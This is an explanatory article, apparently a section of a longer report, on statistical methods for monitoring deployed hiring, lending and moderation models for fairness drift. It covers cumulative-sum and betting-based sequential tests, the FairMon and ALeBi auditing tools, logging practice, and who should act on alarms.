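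*KAISEN* (2026) applies a cumulative sum to clinical risk models. It compares error rates for commercially insured patients with those for patients who are uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. Each window contains 1,200 patients. The paper reports both the detection delay and the average time between false alarms, because a monitor could avoid all false alarms by never sounding, or avoid any delay by always sounding.

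### Betting that the model is unfair

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, designed a test that an auditor can check as often as they like. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on the model's decisions before seeing them. After each pair of applicants, one from each group, the stake K changes as follows:

new K = K × [1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B)]

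Y is 1 if the model selects the applicant and 0 otherwise. The auditor fixes λ, the size and direction of the bet, in advance. If the model selects both groups equally often, gains and losses cancel out on average, whatever the betting strategy. If the selection rates continue to differ, a good strategy makes the stake grow exponentially.

The auditor declares the model unfair when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false alarm. For a 5% risk, the stake has to reach 20. The guarantee comes from a theorem called Ville's inequality:

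P(K ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α if the model is fair

The 5% risk therefore covers the whole life of the monitor, no matter how often the auditor looks or when they decide to stop.

Suppose the auditor of the employer's model always bets 0.1 of the current stake on group A. The stake grows by 10% when the model selects only the group A applicant in a pair, and shrinks by 10% when it selects only the group B applicant. In two typical weeks, the model selects only the group A applicant in 57 pairs, only the group B applicant in 43, and both or neither in 100. The table shows the stake next to the cumulative sum, without random variation.

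| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum (alarm at 0.10) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | | |
| Stake (alarm at 20) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 15.0 | 23.5 |

In practice the auditor does not know the best bet. Chugg and colleagues start λ at zero and adjust it after each result, which takes somewhat longer. They prove that the expected number of pairs before detection is at most of the order of

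(1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α))

where Δ is the true gap. Halving the gap makes detection take at least four times as long.

The comparison in the table favours the betting method, because that method tests for any gap, while the cumulative sum counts only the part of a gap above 0.05. The auditor can also build a tolerance into the bets, but the delay then depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, a gap of 0.07 would take around 90 weeks to detect, even with the best fixed bet. The cumulative sum is much faster because it is set to allow a false alarm every few months. That may suit an employer that can investigate an alarm cheaply, but a regulator about to accuse a company has good reason to wait for stronger evidence.

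If an auditor's money runs out before the stake reaches 20, they can use a single random draw to decide the result. With a stake of 15, they would declare the model unfair with a probability of 15/20. The 5% guarantee still holds, but a company could easily object to being accused on the basis of a random draw.

Chugg and colleagues tried the betting method on archived credit, census and health insurance data, and compared it with a conventional test repeated on successive batches of records. Without correction for the repetition, the conventional test produced far too many false alarms. In the few cases where it detected bias sooner than betting did, its false alarm rate was around 50% or higher. The corrected test usually took longer than betting to detect bias. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and betting again detected the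 bias sooner than the corrected test. The betting method is not guaranteed to detect a gap that opens and then closes again.

An employer with many vacancies, like pymetrics's clients, would want to test each job separately. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) gives each stream of decisions its own stake. If the employer has 50 jobs and raises an alarm whenever any stake reaches 20, the total risk of a false alarm can be far above 5%. Raising an alarm only when a stake reaches 1,000 would bring the risk back to 5%, but detecting bias would take longer.

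### Trials of FAPE and FairMon

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a cumulative sum as part of a framework called FAPE (Fairness Auditing for Production Environments). Narla first used Fairlearn to correct models by giving each group its own threshold, then simulated each model's selection gap moving 60% of the way back to its original size. The monitor added up the amounts by which the gap exceeded 0.11 and raised an alarm when the total passed 0.1.

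Narla tested 21 combinations of model and dataset. The monitor flagged nine almost immediately, because the correction had never brought their gaps below the conventional limit of 0.1. In one of these, the gap had fallen from 0.29 to 0.19, which an audit could have recorded as an improvement. The monitor flagged five more after seven or eight steps of the simulated shift, and never flagged the other seven. In one of those seven, the gap drifted from 0.01 to about 0.13, but the simulation ended before the excess had accumulated enough to trigger an alarm.

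The five models flagged during the shift all came from the same law school dataset, so they are not five independent successes. The simulated gap also grew at a constant rate, so the trial is a poor guide to how often ordinary variation would set off the alarm.

FairMon is a free tool that makes monitors easier to write (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, *FairMon*, 2026). The user states a condition in a short formula, for example that the false positive rates of two groups differ by more than a set amount. The software updates the rates as records arrive, plots them and warns the user when the condition holds. The researchers replayed the COMPAS data through it using a 13-line specification, where their earlier system needed 30 lines.

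Baumeister and colleagues also applied FairMon to real content moderation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision in a public database. For Google Play in December 2025, the share of automated decisions stayed above 90% for Italian and English content. For German content, it often fell below 80%, then rose to nearly 100% at weekends. They suggest that Google may have too few human moderators who are fluent in some languages. The database does not record which decisions were wrong, so the pattern does not show whether German speakers were treated better or worse.

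FairMon can raise an alarm after very few records, because it compares the estimated difference directly with the limit. To reduce this problem, the user can pull early estimates towards an expected value. Suppose the expected selection rate is 50% and the user gives it the weight of 20 applicants. If the model selects the first three people from a group, the estimate is (3 + 10)/(3 + 20), or 57%, instead of 100%. This makes early alarms less likely but, unlike betting, does not limit the overall risk of a false alarm.

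### When the owner changes the model

A thorough audit can take months, and the owner may replace the model before the auditor has finished. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study which replacements would leave the audited result unchanged. The auditor gets the current model's decisions on a sample of people from each group and a description of the kinds of model the owner might adopt. The auditor estimates the current gap in selection rates, then looks for possible replacements with nearly the same gap. The number of people needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error requires about four times as many people.

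In the experiments, the current model was a simple statistical one, and the possible replacements were neural networks or random forests, which combine many decision trees. With a sample of 1,000, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on the COMPAS data and by 0.8 points on a set of student records.

An owner who chose from the approved replacements could update the model without a new audit each time. But the method preserves the gap whatever its size, so if the current model has a gap of 20 points, the replacements will too. It also assumes that the owner describes the possible updates honestly and that the same kinds of people keep applying.

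An auditor who can query a model can also save effort by choosing the queries carefully. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a method called ALeBi. Each query contains one person from each group, and the answer reveals only the difference between the model's decisions. The auditor keeps a list of the patterns of bias that fit the answers so far, and sends a query only if those patterns predict different answers to it.

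Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a bank's model rejects women on low incomes while accepting men on the same incomes, or treats men and women alike. Querying the model about a man and a woman on the same low income would distinguish between these patterns. If the model accepts all high earners under both patterns, a query about two high earners would not help. Choosing queries this way can also show the auditor where the gap is largest, which a single average cannot.

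Ajarra and Basu prove that reconstructing the full model from such answers is computationally hard in general. This difficulty may make owners more willing to allow queries. They also describe a version for owners who falsify some answers. The auditor asks about several similar cases and takes the most common answer, which works only if the owner falsifies fewer than half of the answers and the model treats similar cases alike.

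ALeBi measures how a model treats the cases in the auditor's pool. If different people start to apply, the auditor has to refresh the pool to detect the effect.

### What to record

An employer that wants to monitor a hiring system for bias needs to log every decision. Each entry should include the date, the model version, the inputs, the score, the threshold, the decision and what staff did with it. For a language model, it should also include the prompt. Without the version and the threshold, the employer can't tell whether a new gap between groups came from an update or from a change in the applicants. The employer also needs each applicant's demographic group, which it can store separately with restricted access.

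Each entry also needs an identifier so that the employer can match the decision to an outcome that arrives months later. AWS includes this kind of matching in the monitoring software it now recommends.

Few developers seem to keep such records. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 GitHub projects that showed some concern for responsible AI. Of 5,733 calls to specialised software libraries, 89.3% concerned privacy and only 2.1% fairness. The researchers found that logging fairness measures was not part of current practice. Projects without such concern probably log even less, though companies may keep better records in private code.

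### Late outcomes and small groups

Measures that depend on outcomes, such as the false positive rate, can't be calculated until those outcomes are known, and the outcomes of rejected applicants never become known. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of loan defaults, which can take so long to appear that a lender learns of a problem too late. It distinguishes monitoring that uses outcomes from monitoring that must work without them.

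An employer whose model predicts who will leave within a year can't avoid the wait by starting with the outcomes it already has. After three months, it knows about some of the people who left, but it can't yet confirm that anyone has stayed for a year. It therefore can't calculate the model's false positive rate, which is the share of people who stay that the model predicted would leave.

Collecting enough outcomes to detect a shift adds to this wait. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) tests a monitor that uses outcomes to check calibration. The monitor detected weak, partial shifts in 96.2% of runs, but only after 1,919 observations on average. At 200 applicants a week, that would take nearly ten weeks after the first outcomes arrived. In the meantime, the employer can watch selection rates and the mix of applicants, but neither would reveal a change in error rates that does not affect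 selection rates.

Detection takes even longer when one group is small, because that group's size limits how much evidence an auditor can collect. If only ten applicants a week came from group B, an auditor using the earlier bets could form only ten pairs a week and would take more than a year to detect the gap of 0.07, instead of seven weeks.

Small groups can also produce alarming figures by chance. Narla's COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model's largest gap in error rates between groups was 1.00, the maximum possible, but it fell to about 0.30 when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people. Leaving out small groups makes the figures more stable, but then nobody monitors how the model treats those people. Collecting data over longer periods would keep these groups in the analysis but delay the results.

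### Who should act on an alarm

Someone who knows the data should check an alarm before anyone acts on it, because lost records or a redesigned application form can also move a figure past its limit. The calibration monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* also raises an alarm when a model becomes better calibrated, so that person has to check whether the change is an improvement.

These checks take time, and staff may stop making them if most alarms are false. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulates 30 days of monitoring with five common methods for detecting changes in data, and warns that even methods with an acceptable false alarm rate for a single test can produce so many alerts that engineers ignore them or switch them off.

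If the alarm is real, the organisation has to decide whether to suspend the model, change it or accept the gap. This is a decision about who should bear the model's mistakes, so whoever is responsible for the hiring or the benefits should make it, not the data scientists alone. The organisation should name this person before launch and give them the authority to stop the system.

Automatic correction is risky. Fairlearn's correction widened the selection gap in three of the four cases where Narla found that it started below 0.05. In a test on consumer loans, the correction nearly equalised predicted default rates across income groups by raising them from under 4% to about 40% in every group, although only 20% of the borrowers defaulted. Part of the increase came from a change in how the software chose thresholds. A monitor that measured only the gap would have recorded the correction as a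 success.

Vadlamani and colleagues point out that owners have to correct a live system quickly, which usually rules out retraining the whole model. Owners therefore need a fallback, such as an earlier version or manual review. The fallback needs monitoring too, since human reviewers can be biased, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were.

When a company monitors its own system for bias, the alerts normally go only to the company. A regulator could require companies to report these alerts, or could run its own monitor where decisions are public, as they are in the EU's database of content moderation decisions.

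### Evidence from live systems

Most of these methods have been tested only in the laboratory. Chugg, Narla, and Ajarra and Basu all used archived data, and the shifts in the FAPE and KAISEN tests were artificial. With an artificial shift, researchers know exactly when the bias begins, so they can measure precisely how long a method takes to detect it. But they can't learn how bias usually develops in practice, or whether an organisation would respond to the alarm.

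*Fairness Drift* (2026) provides evidence of drift in a live model that values homes for property tax. Across three deployments, the model could reduce inequality in the tax burden by price and race compared with the older process, but did not always do so. Between deployments, the valuations stayed fixed while the market moved. Suppose the model correctly values two homes in different districts at $200,000 each, and prices then rise by 20% in the first district but stay flat in the second. The owner in the second district now pays too large a share of the tax, although the model has not changed. The tax authority could predict this drift from sale prices alone, but the study measured it in retrospect and did not test an alarm.

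FairMon analysed real moderation decisions after they had been made, and nobody has shown that its findings led Google to change anything. AWS sold Clarify for use on live systems, but that is not evidence that its alerts were correct.

The best evidence that monitoring can reduce bias in a live system still comes from the outside tests of Meta's Variance Reduction System. Meta had advantages that most organisations lack. It learned immediately who had seen an advert, could count hundreds or thousands of showings, and could correct the audience before the advert finished. An employer that gets 200 applicants a week and waits a year for outcomes has much less data for detecting and correcting bias.
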